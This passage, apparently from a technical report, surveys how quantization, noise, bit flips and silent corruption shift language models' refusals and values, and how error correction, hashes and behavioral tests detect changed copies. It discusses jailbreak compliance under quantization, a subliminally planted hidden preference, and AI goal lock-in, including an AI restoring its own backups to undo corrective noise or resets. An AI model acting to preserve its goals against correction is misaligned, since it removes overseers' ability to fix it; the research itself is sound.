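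The earlier formula for weak noise explains why the two columns for each model behave differently. Near a minimum of the loss, the formula's squared term dominates, so an error of either sign raises the loss, and halving the error cuts the rise to about a quarter. Compliance with borderline requests has no reason to be at a minimum, so it changes roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error roughly halves the change, reversing the error's sign reverses the change, and over random errors the change averages to about zero.

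Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, but rounding errors may still produce much the same distribution of shifts as random errors. The six random versions of Llama had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average and could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-3B's shift is nearly three standard deviations out, which is harder to attribute to chance, although six random versions give only a rough idea of the spread.

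Kaya also measured the projection on the refusal direction. As expected, the real error moved it toward compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and toward refusal in Llama, and the mirrored error moved it the other way. But the projection also moved in builds whose behavior stayed the same. For example, one random error lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection almost as much as the real one without making the model significantly more compliant. Measuring the projection therefore can't replace testing the model's replies.

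### How scoring can create a change

A refusal detector makes mistakes, and rounding can change how many it makes. If a model truly refuses a share r of requests, and the detector catches a share s of refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other replies, then

measured refusal rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Suppose a model refuses 60% of prompts both before and after its weights are rounded, and the detector never counts a non-refusal as a refusal. If the detector catches 80% of the original model's refusals but only 70% of the rounded model's, because rounding changed their wording, measured refusal falls from 48% to 42% even though the true rate is the same.

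Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested how well a standard keyword list detects refusals from eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Two people labeled a sample of replies by hand, and the list found only a third of the refusals. It missed refusals with curly apostrophes and those that came after a long preamble. The sample deliberately included many such cases, but even without them the list found only 60% of refusals.

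Measured with a corrected keyword list, refusal fell by 4.7 points when the weights were in NF4. After calibrating this against the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimated that refusal actually fell by 3.6 points and harmful replies rose by 2.6 points. The remaining 1.0 point is an increase in replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help.

The corrected estimates also have weaknesses. They assume that rounding doesn't change the share of truly harmful replies among those given the same labels by the automatic detectors. If that share were 2.6 points lower after rounding, the rise in harmful replies would disappear. The two annotators also agreed only modestly before they settled their differences. Still, another classifier showed the same direction of change as the corrected list in all eight models, so scoring errors are more likely to have exaggerated the fall than to have created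 it.

In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, automatic scoring erred the other way. Harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to the judge, 11.0 according to a separate safety classifier, and 19.4 according to human labels, though the last figure has a wide margin of error. Many replies reached a length limit just as they began to comply. Kaya, who did the human labeling alone, counted these as harmful, while the judge often did not.

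Ability scores can also depend on the scoring method, which matters for deciding what fails first. Abbas and colleagues tested whether one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, could tell correct answers from hallucinated ones. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points or lowered it by 13.6, depending on the scoring method. A researcher could conclude from the same weights and questions that ability had improved while refusal failed, or that both had failed.

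### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing averages with single cases. The safety basin describes how a model usually behaves when its weights are perturbed in random directions, but a 4-bit build has one fixed error. That error was about 9% of the size of the weights in Kaya's models, while Peng and colleagues' LLaMA2 still refused the virus request at 25% in one direction. A model can be well inside the basin and still have a refusal rate on harder prompts that differs from the original's by several points.

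The choice of requests matters for the same reason. Ferrara used plainly harmful requests, as did Peng and colleagues, and the undamaged models nearly always refused them. Under the margin model, small errors should change few of those decisions. Kaya's jailbreak prompts succeeded against the original Llama 45% of the time, so many of them were probably close to the boundary.

Builds with the same number of bits also contain different errors. In Kaya's test, AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, much as round-to-nearest did, but left Llama almost unchanged. Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit format from llama.cpp, shifted neither model. Kadadekar likewise found that no Q4_K_M build changed refusal by more than 2.7 points, as scored by the judge. These results are encouraging for Q4_K_M, but both studies covered only small models, and Kaya found nothing that predicts which builds will shift.

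Even the same model and method can give opposite results. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 20.9 points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model was 5.2 points less compliant. Kadadekar tested with direct harmful requests, and Kaya with jailbreaks. GPTQ's rounding also depends on the tool and sample text used, so the two builds probably contain different errors.

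Model size may explain why Ferrara's 27-billion-parameter model was so stable. All the large losses of refusal occurred in models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models have wider basins and, in most tests, fewer decisions that rounding can change. However, Ferrara studied only a few large models, and none of this work tested refusal in the largest current systems.

### How far refusal stands for values

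Refusal is easy to count, but it covers only part of what people mean by a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure, based on a model's answers to 550 questions across 11 topics. Each question calls for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration. Another model labels each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The tested model's value on a topic is the average share of each label, so its measured values can change even if it refuses just as often.

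The two measures overlap, though. Training Llama-3-3B on real conversations with an older chatbot raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot often gave neutral answers in the style of a refusal. They studied changes during training, not noise or rounding, but someone could ask a damaged copy of a model the same questions.

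Ferrara found that a model can refuse harmful requests and still express stereotypes. Qwen3.6-27B did both, expressing a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers even though it avoided biased answers on a multiple-choice test. It is unclear whether rounding made this worse. One judge's ratings put the rate at 4.2% for the 4-bit build and 7.8% for the 1-bit build, but a more independent judge's ratings put it at 23.8% and 26.6%, with no rise over the last reduction in precision.

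Other changes in the content of models' answers have been small or hard to interpret. Kurtskhalia (2026), in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, found that a 4-bit build of Qwen3-8B gave less varied recommendations. The chance that two answers to the same question named the same brand rose by 5.1 points, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions showed no significant change. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rounding reduced toxic language in every model tested. The rounded models also gave fewer useful answers, which may account for some of the reduction.

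A preference can be far more sensitive to rounding than these results suggest. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden liking for pandas through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They trained it on number sequences that never mentioned pandas but were written by a model instructed to love them. When asked for its favorite animal, the trained model gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

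Rounding to 4 bits with a method called HQQ raised the probability to about 64%. NF4, another 4-bit method, lowered it to about 29%, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by at most 4%. The neutral models barely changed. Shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of weights left the preference at 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. As in Kaya's experiments, the arrangement of the errors mattered more than their size.

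Masud and Shefa also trained models on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong. The same two rounding methods then left it within 4% of its original strength. Two preferences that are about equally strong before rounding can therefore differ greatly in how well they survive it, depending on how the model acquired them. Most safety training is explicit, so refusal may be more like the stable preference. But a favorite animal is not a moral value, and the result covers only one preference in one model.

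None of these studies measured a chat model's moral priorities before and after noise or rounding. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, made this kind of measurement in much simpler networks that chose between keeping a promise and helping more people. Ji trained pairs of 322-parameter networks that differed only in which consideration came first. Moving a promise-keeping network's weights three-quarters of the way toward those of the other network in its pair made it choose the larger group in 97.5% of conflicts, compared with 2.0% for random changes of the same size.

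In another of Ji's experiments, random changes to the weights made the networks less competent before changing their priorities. The networks almost never started favoring helping the larger group over keeping a promise, but their accuracy fell from 100% to 91.1% on easy cases, in which one option both kept the promise and helped more people. Their answers also changed more often when Ji swapped the order of the options.

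The result was different when only two weights held the priorities. Ji built a model that expressed the importance of an ordinary promise and of a formal pledge as one number each, then changed both numbers at random by about 80% of their combined size. In cases where breaking an ordinary promise would help only one or two more people, the model kept the promise 91.7% of the time before the changes and 56.7% after. Ji left the weights for reading the options unchanged, so that ability was unaffected. A priority spread over many weights may therefore resist random damage much better than one that depends on a few, but nobody has shown which arrangement is closer to how a large chat model stores its values.

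## Keeping the stored bits exact: error correction and checksums

Unlike the analog chips described earlier, digital memory stores bits that are either right or wrong, so a computer can find a wrong bit and restore it exactly. The weights can then stay the same for as long as someone maintains the hardware.

### Why bits flip

A GPU's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and anything that adds or drains enough charge can flip the bit. An energetic particle, such as one from a cosmic ray, can do this by leaving a trail of charge in the silicon. Changes in temperature or voltage can also flip bits. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that GPUs have become more vulnerable as their transistors and operating voltages have shrunk. Software can also cause flips by repeatedly accessing the same rows of memory, which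 disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the A6000 this way, and NVIDIA's response was to switch on error correction.

For hardware on the ground, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, are more concerned about aging parts and manufacturing defects than about particles. These faults can cause errors that come and go with temperature or workload. A defective processor can also calculate a wrong number, which the memory then stores exactly as it received it.

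AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips, exposing them to extra heat and mechanical stress. Ko and colleagues compare two large surveys. ByteDance's servers, which used ordinary memory, had 0.07 errors per device per month, while Huawei's AI chips, which used an older type of HBM, had 35. The comparison is rough because one permanent fault in heavily used memory can cause many errors. Newer HBM corrects many of its errors internally.

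### How often GPU memory fails

Most AI chips protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware repair a single flip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counted the errors that ECC could not repair on Delta, an academic supercomputer with 448 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and 608 newer H100s. There were 34 on the A100s and 24 on the H100s over a combined 11.7 million GPU-hours. The table compares these rates with one from Meta, which Ko and colleagues cite, and with Google's estimate for a chip in orbit.

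| Chips | Event | Average time between events, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100s on Delta | Uncorrectable memory error | 32 years |
| H100s on Delta | Uncorrectable memory error | 10 years |
| Meta's H100s, training Llama 3 | Job interrupted by such an error | 34 years |
| Google's TPU, estimate for orbit | Uncorrectable memory error | 3.5 months |

Failures that are rare for one chip are common in a large cluster. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, so such failures stopped its training run about every 18 hours.

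NVIDIA's software also counts repeated single flips at the same address as uncorrectable. Only one of the 34 errors on the A100s was a true double flip, compared with 17 of the 24 on the H100s. A GPU normally responds by replacing the bad row of memory with a spare, but this failed for eight of the H100 errors. In one case, the machine was out of service for 19 hours.

### AI chips in orbit

In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate error rates for a chip in orbit. They tested a Google TPU, a data-center AI chip, in a proton beam. It produced a silent error about every 17 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and an uncorrectable memory error about every 44. They expect a shielded chip in orbit to absorb about 150 rads a year, which implies roughly nine silent errors and three or four uncorrectable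 memory errors.

If the chip ran the model once per second, about one run in three million would go wrong. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this acceptable for answering users but say the effect on training needs more study. Most silent errors came from the processor and its small on-chip memory, not from the HBM that holds the weights. Lasting radiation damage seems a smaller problem, because the HBM became unreliable only after 2,000 rads, well above the 750 rads expected in five years.

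A satellite with four of Google's TPUs has since launched, on October 1, 2026, partly to find out how the chips handle radiation (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Beals (2026) announced the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit on October 30, in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The response shows that the hardware works in orbit, but testing the beam estimates will take many months of error counts.

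The off-the-shelf memory in small satellites typically has no ECC, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026).

### How a code repairs a flip

A small code that protects four data bits with three check bits shows how ECC works. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7 and put the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit belongs to a group of positions:

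- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

When the memory stores the data, it sets the check bits so that every group contains an even number of 1s. If the bit at position 6 later flips, groups 2 and 4 become odd while group 1 stays even. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the memory controller flips bit 6 back.

Another check bit makes the total number of 1s even, so the controller can distinguish one flip from two. One flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but make at least one group odd, so the controller can detect the error but can't locate the flipped bits. With eight check bits for 64 data bits, the same design can correct any single flip in the 72-bit word and detect any two.

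Three flips make the total odd, just as one flip does, so the controller may "repair" a fourth bit that was correct and report no problem. GPUs use longer words, with 256 data bits and 16 check bits. Ko and colleagues calculate that the GPU code detects about 99.6% of errors with more than two flips but can't correct them.

Detecting an error in a deployed model's weights is nearly as good as correcting it, because the weights don't change during inference and the operator can reload them from a reference copy. The dangerous errors are the few that the error-correcting code misses or corrects wrongly.

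### Scrubbing

In memory with ECC, a single flip does no harm unless a second one occurs in the same word. To prevent flips from building up, the memory controller can scrub the memory by regularly reading every word, repairing any single flip and writing the word back.

Suppose a model has 8 billion 16-bit weights, or 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, and each bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of flipping between scrubs. Without ECC, the expected number of flips in that time is

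1.28 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.13

With ECC, the weights fill 2 billion words of 72 bits, and each word contains 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits. The expected number of uncorrectable words is

2 × 10⁹ × 2,556 × (10⁻¹²)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²

The unprotected model would have a flip about every eight hours, while the protected model with hourly scrubbing would have an uncorrectable word about every 22 million years. Scrubbing twice as often would halve the rate of uncorrectable words, because there would be twice as many intervals but an uncorrectable word would be a quarter as likely in each.

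### When flips come in clusters

Squaring 10⁻¹² assumes that flips in the same word are independent. Real faults often break this assumption. One particle can disturb several neighboring cells. Ko and colleagues describe a circuit in recent HBM that serves 32 bits at a time, so a single defect there can corrupt all 32. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* warns that stacking memory makes clustered flips more likely.

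Clustering makes double flips far more common. At the rate seen on Delta's H100s, the 16 GB that hold the example model's weights would have a double flip about every 86 years, rather than every 22 million years as estimated for independent flips. To match the H100 rate, dozens of independent flips would have to hit those weights every hour. Even Huawei's older HBM, which had no internal correction, averaged only 35 errors a month per device.

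Clustered faults usually cause interruptions rather than silent changes. When Ko and colleagues simulated faults of up to 32 bits, a conventional error-correction scheme corrected almost none of them but detected 99.996%.

### Hashes and copies

ECC protects weights in memory, and a cryptographic hash can check them on disk or after a download. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and an accidental change has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the hash the same. Simpler checksums also catch most accidental changes, but an attacker can easily alter a file so that its checksum still matches.

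Files on disk need checking. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) recounts a 2007 study in which CERN, the particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 MB permanently corrupted. If the 500 errors it detected account for all the damage, each corrupted about a quarter of a megabyte on average, the size of 128,000 weights at 16 bits each. At that rate, a 16 GB model file would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of containing an error. Storage has changed since 2007, so the rate today may be quite different.

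A matching hash does not rule out tampering if someone could have replaced both the model and its published hash, so the developer should sign the hash or store it separately. Software that checks the file only when it loads the model will miss any later change in GPU memory, unless the operator hashes the loaded weights again.

A hash can't repair anything, but extra copies can. With three copies, software can take the majority value of each bit, which gives a wrong result only if two copies have the same bit wrong. For the example model, the expected number of such bits between scrubs is

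3 × (10⁻¹²)² × 1.28 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³

A majority vote over three copies is about 13 times better than ECC, but it triples the storage, whereas ECC adds only an eighth. Combining copies with a hash is more efficient, because the hash identifies an intact copy and one is enough. The copies also need to fail independently, so a majority vote doesn't help if the same faulty machine wrote all three.

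### Cheaper range checks

Some methods only prevent the extreme values that usually ruin a model, rather than keeping every bit exact. Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard divides the possible values into ranges and uses the GPU's 16 check bits to protect each number's range instead of its individual bits. If a fault moves a number into a different range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the original range. One version can handle faults that corrupt up to 64 bits in a block, and it preserved Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy even when one bit in a million flipped.

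In an example with four ranges, all magnitudes below 2 share a range with a typical value of 0.5. If a flip turns a weight of 0.02 into 6.8 × 10³⁶, RangeGuard replaces the corrupted value with 0.5. This is still 25 times too large, but much less likely to ruin the model. If a flip turns 0.02 into 0.32, RangeGuard does nothing, because both values are in the same range.

These ranges depend only on the exponent, so RangeGuard also misses sign flips. This matters little for accidental flips, but an attacker could evade a range check with the chosen sign flips or in-range flips described earlier.

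Another method, Weight Nulling, uses the lowest bit of each weight as a check bit and sets the weight to zero if the check fails. Ko and colleagues calculate that it misses a quarter of faults that flip two adjacent bits and half of those that affect up to 16 bits. Zeroing a damaged weight is usually safe, but it could be disastrous if the weight is a super weight.

### Errors in computation

ECC can deliver a correct weight to the processor, but it doesn't check the calculation that follows. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that about one in 1,000 machines at Meta had silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without warning. Chai and colleagues distinguish silent corruption from faults that have no effect on the output and from faults that crash the program, which the operator can notice.

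Checksums can cover some calculations too. A linear layer computes y = Wx, so the sum of the outputs should equal the dot product of the activations x and the column sums of W. Software can store the column sums in advance and compare the two results. Rounding makes them differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the test needs a tolerance and will miss small errors. Altenbernd and colleagues say this approach works for matrix multiplication but doesn't easily extend to nonlinear functions.

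*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining ECC and scrubbing for memory, repeated or independent calculation for critical results, and sanity checks on the output. An isolated processor error while a model is answering a question leaves the stored weights correct and does not affect the next answer, but an error during training can become part of the weights.

### Silent corruption during training

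Silent errors occur in large training runs. Altenbernd and colleagues report that Google had disruptions from them every week or two while training its Gemini models, and that Meta had six in 54 days while training Llama 3. ECC and hashes can't undo this damage, because the developer saves the corrupted weights, and a hash taken afterward only helps preserve them exactly.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied the problem on real faulty hardware. A cloud company gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests, and they trained identical models on these and on healthy machines. They set up the software to give exactly the same results on every healthy machine, so any difference came from a hardware error.

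In a test that compared results layer by layer, three of the faulty machines made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong. Errors often came in bursts. Their effect on the gradients was small, with an error of at most 5.1% of the true gradient's size at any step on any machine.

Over many steps, the weights on faulty machines drifted away from those on healthy ones, although the loss stayed similar. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models, most faulty machines produced models about as good as those from a healthy machine. But on some machines the loss spiked, and in a few cases the weights became useless.

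Altenbernd and colleagues instead simulated faults in the matrix calculations of a single GPU, using models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Faults in every type of calculation they tested changed the final weights, usually without a noticeable change in loss. The most harmful faults occurred while the GPU was computing gradients, and some raised the gradient's overall size from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Repeating the latest training step after detecting a suspicious update largely prevented the damage. The simulated faults were much more frequent than real ones, so the results show the possible effects of faults but not how often they occur in practice.

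Detectors still miss some faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) presents a detector that caught 71% of simulated faults in Llama-3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. The detector caught 78–86% of faults that corrupted 100,000 values but only 41–43% of those that corrupted ten.

Developers who train several copies of a model in parallel can compare checksums of their weights after each step, which reveals an error that affects only one copy. But the copies share their gradients, so if one machine calculates a wrong gradient, every copy makes the same wrong update and the checksums still match.

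Drift in the weights is not evidence of harm on its own, because two healthy training runs that use the same data in a different order also end up with different weights. But similar loss doesn't show that the model's values stayed similar. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Altenbernd and colleagues tested whether the corrupted models refused harmful requests as often as the healthy ones.

### Exact bits and changed behavior

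A model can behave differently even when its stored bits are exact. Earlier tests showed that grouping requests differently can change some answers. New hardware or software can do the same, and a different system prompt can change far more.

A 4-bit build of a model differs from the original in nearly every weight, so its hash is completely different even if it behaves almost the same. The developer can publish a separate hash for the build so users can confirm they have the right file, but they have to test the model to find out whether rounding weakened its refusals.

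### Could error correction preserve an AI's goals?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that could do roughly any mental work that humans can. Formation Research, which studies how values or regimes could become permanent, summarizes the argument as saying that AGI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, that error correction could keep them exact, and that copies in different places could survive large accidents. An institution built on such a system might last until a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action stopped it.

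The figures for storage support this argument. With independent flips and hourly scrubbing, the example model would have about 0.04 uncorrectable words in a million years and about 45,000 in a trillion years. Clustered faults would increase these numbers considerably, but the operator could repair the damage from any intact copy. The hardware would wear out many times, and each replacement could start with a copy whose hash matched the original. This depends on someone, or some AI system, continuing the maintenance.

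Critics object that an AI's goals may not be separate from the rest of its mind. If the goals were in a separate file, the AI could keep learning while error correction protected that file. In current neural networks, the same weights store knowledge, skills and values, so further training can change all of them. Freezing the weights would preserve the values but also stop the AI from learning through its weights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, among other measures, keeping an unchanged copy of the AI to consult or return to if later versions drift. This could work, but someone would have to recognize the drift, and a checksum can't distinguish a change in values from ordinary learning.

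Other critics say the argument expects too much of error correction, because preserving an AI's weights does not ensure that it behaves as intended. An AI with exactly the same weights may face situations that its training never covered, and its goals may lead it to do things that nobody intended. This is a strong objection to the idea that error correction could keep an AI safe, but a weaker one to the claim about lock-in, because an AI could hold on to power for a very long time without doing what its makers wanted.

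Formation Research accepts that error correction could preserve values and looks for ways to break a harmful lock-in. One proposal is to add random noise to the AI's weights while it runs. Formation Research acknowledges that this would probably also make the AI less capable. The earlier experiments suggest that the method would be crude, since weak noise left most refusals intact. An AI that controlled its own backups could also restore the original weights.

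Another proposal is to restart the AI regularly, or reset it to an earlier version, so that it loses control for a while and others can intervene. However, a reset would also restore the AI's earlier values, and an institution might use resets deliberately to keep those values from drifting.

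## Testing whether a changed copy still behaves the same

A hash shows only whether two files are identical. It can't help when a company has rounded the weights on purpose, when the weights are on an analog chip, or when no exact copy survives. In those cases someone has to run the changed copy and compare its behavior with the original's. Comparing behavior can also reveal faults outside the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites software bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks.

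### Replaying stored outputs

The easiest test is to save the original's answers to a fixed list of prompts, run the same prompts on the copy, and compare the text. The software should always pick the highest-scoring token, so random sampling doesn't cause differences. Once the answers are saved, the tester no longer needs the original.

If the setup is strictly repeatable, any mismatch means something has changed. When Kaya ran 100 prompts twice on the same weights, every reply was identical. A match is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the prompts may not use a damaged weight.

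Requiring a quantized copy to give exactly the same replies as the original is too strict. In Kaya's three models, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit builds' replies matched the original's token for token, even though the builds predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals. A mismatch therefore confirms only that the weights differ, which the tester already knew.

The most sensitive prompts are those where the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues analyzed what happens as the temperature, which sets how randomly the software picks tokens, approaches zero. They found that even a tiny change in the weights becomes easy to detect if the top two tokens are equally likely, while a small change becomes almost impossible to detect if one token is clearly the most likely.

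The B3IT method needs only the text of a model's answers. It sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later compares them with three new answers to each. If two tokens tie exactly on each prompt, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five. After a small change that breaks the ties, the model repeats the same token on all five prompts nearly every time.

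Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on copies of nine models that they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed copy gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT reached 0.90 overall and 0.87 for copies with a single step of fine-tuning. It also flagged 8 of 53 commercial services over 23 days. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that its service had switched to a different model.

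Prompts where the model's top two tokens are nearly tied are good for detecting small changes in a copy, but they are a poor test of its values. A plainly harmful request that the model refuses by a wide margin is almost useless for detecting small changes, but how the copy answers it matters far more than which token it produces first after a random prompt.

### How much an unchanged copy varies

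On an ordinary server, an unchanged model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, on the other requests in the batch, and on the kernel, the small program that does the arithmetic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

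These differences start at near-ties between candidate tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 token choices that Qwen2.5-0.5B made when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices, all of them among the 4.3% with a margin below 0.05. Processing each text alone a second time changed none.

The noise floor is the amount of change that a test finds when the model has not changed. In November 2026, Blagojevich and Sunderland reported how much each part of the serving setup contributes to it. The table gives the number of decisions, out of 2,400, that changed for the two versions of Clef. vLLM, like llama.cpp, is a program that runs language models.

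| What changed | 9-billion version | 27-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit build | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit build | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 build | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 build | 20 | 22 |
| Serving software | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

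One restart isn't enough to measure the floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the larger NVFP4 build a third time, that run differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that an unchanged setup can fail the test if the floor is based on a single pair of runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend running both builds in the same software, restarting the quantized build several times, and recording which kernel ran.

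The main source of noise differs between systems. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports that in text classifiers, altering how the software pads short texts changed 0.99% of labels, while altering the batch size changed almost none. Testers therefore need to measure the noise floor on their own system.

Special kernels that always add numbers in the same order can remove this noise. *Exact on Paper* found no variation between restarts with such kernels, while storing the KV cache in 8 bits still switched 3.91% of answers between right and wrong. The kernels are slower, and *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports that one server handling 32 requests at once ran at 55% of its normal speed with them. A tester can accept that slowdown, but if the company serves its users without these kernels, the test has measured the weights and not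 the service that people receive.

### Likelihood on reference text

A test that takes slightly more compute measures how much probability each copy gives to the same reference text, as perplexity does. It uses the probability of every token, so it can detect changes too small to alter any of the model's top choices.

*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* gives a noise floor for this kind of measurement. Running Qwen3-8B with different kernels produced a KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token text, or about 0.0003 nats per token.

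A likelihood test can therefore detect very small changes. Kaya's half-size rounding error raised Llama's loss by 0.005 nats per token, nearly 20 times that floor, although the comparison is rough because the models and measures differ. Such a small rise is hard to interpret, because the same error clearly changed how often Llama complied with jailbreaks.

The original model can also score the copy's answers, which helps when the tester sees only a company's output. But a company that secretly serves a quantized model can defeat a simple version of this test. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy so that its answers had the same average likelihood as the original's, detection fell to nearly chance. *API-TAIL* (2026) first estimates the temperature from the answers and then counts the unusually unlikely ones, using only one answer per prompt.

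### Comparing distributions of answers

Most services sample their answers at random, so two copies of the same model will write different text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a statistical one: could both sets of answers have come from the same distribution? They collect several answers to each prompt from both copies and calculate

distance = (average match within the original's answers) + (average match within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two)

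A tester can compare two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the original match in 12 positions on average, two from the copy also match in 12, and an answer from the original and one from the copy match in 10. The distance between the original and the copy is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 4.

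Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, all continuing Wikipedia passages. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. It was much less likely to distinguish a 16-bit build from a 32-bit one. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of the 31 commercial Llama services tested, and each service cost less than $1 to test.

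The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code using only the Wikipedia answers, so a narrow set of prompts can reveal a broad change. But the test doesn't show which behaviors changed, and these prompts don't test refusal. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to an agent's choice of tools, which is closer to behavior that matters.

A model's log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, carry more information than the tokens it outputs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" ten times, request one token of output each time, and average the log probability of each leading candidate. They compare these averages with earlier ones, again using shuffling to rule out chance. On altered copies of five models, the method reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for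 the test from Gao and colleagues. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146.

Tracking log probabilities also flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial services over more than four months, though the providers that replied would not share details. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace returned log probabilities. The method can miss a change that affects only later tokens, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

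Serving software commonly adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the original is available, the tester can remove most of this randomness by giving both copies the same seed, the starting value that determines the random numbers. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, more than 98% of the tokens matched. For the rest, they measured how far the copy's token scored below the original's choice. This measure identified a 4-bit build within 300 tokens, almost without error, and resisted the temperature trick.

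Smaller changes took more text to detect. An 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, using different serving software caused differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so the tester has to decide how much variation from software is acceptable before testing for quantization.

All these tests suit a copy that is supposed to be unchanged. A 4-bit build is expected to differ from the original, so it is more useful to test whether the behaviors that matter have changed.

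### Pairing the prompts

A tester gives the original and the changed build the same prompts and labels each pair of replies. Kaya did this for Llama-3.2-3B with 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 180 prompts and the 4-bit build with 139. These counts break down as follows.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

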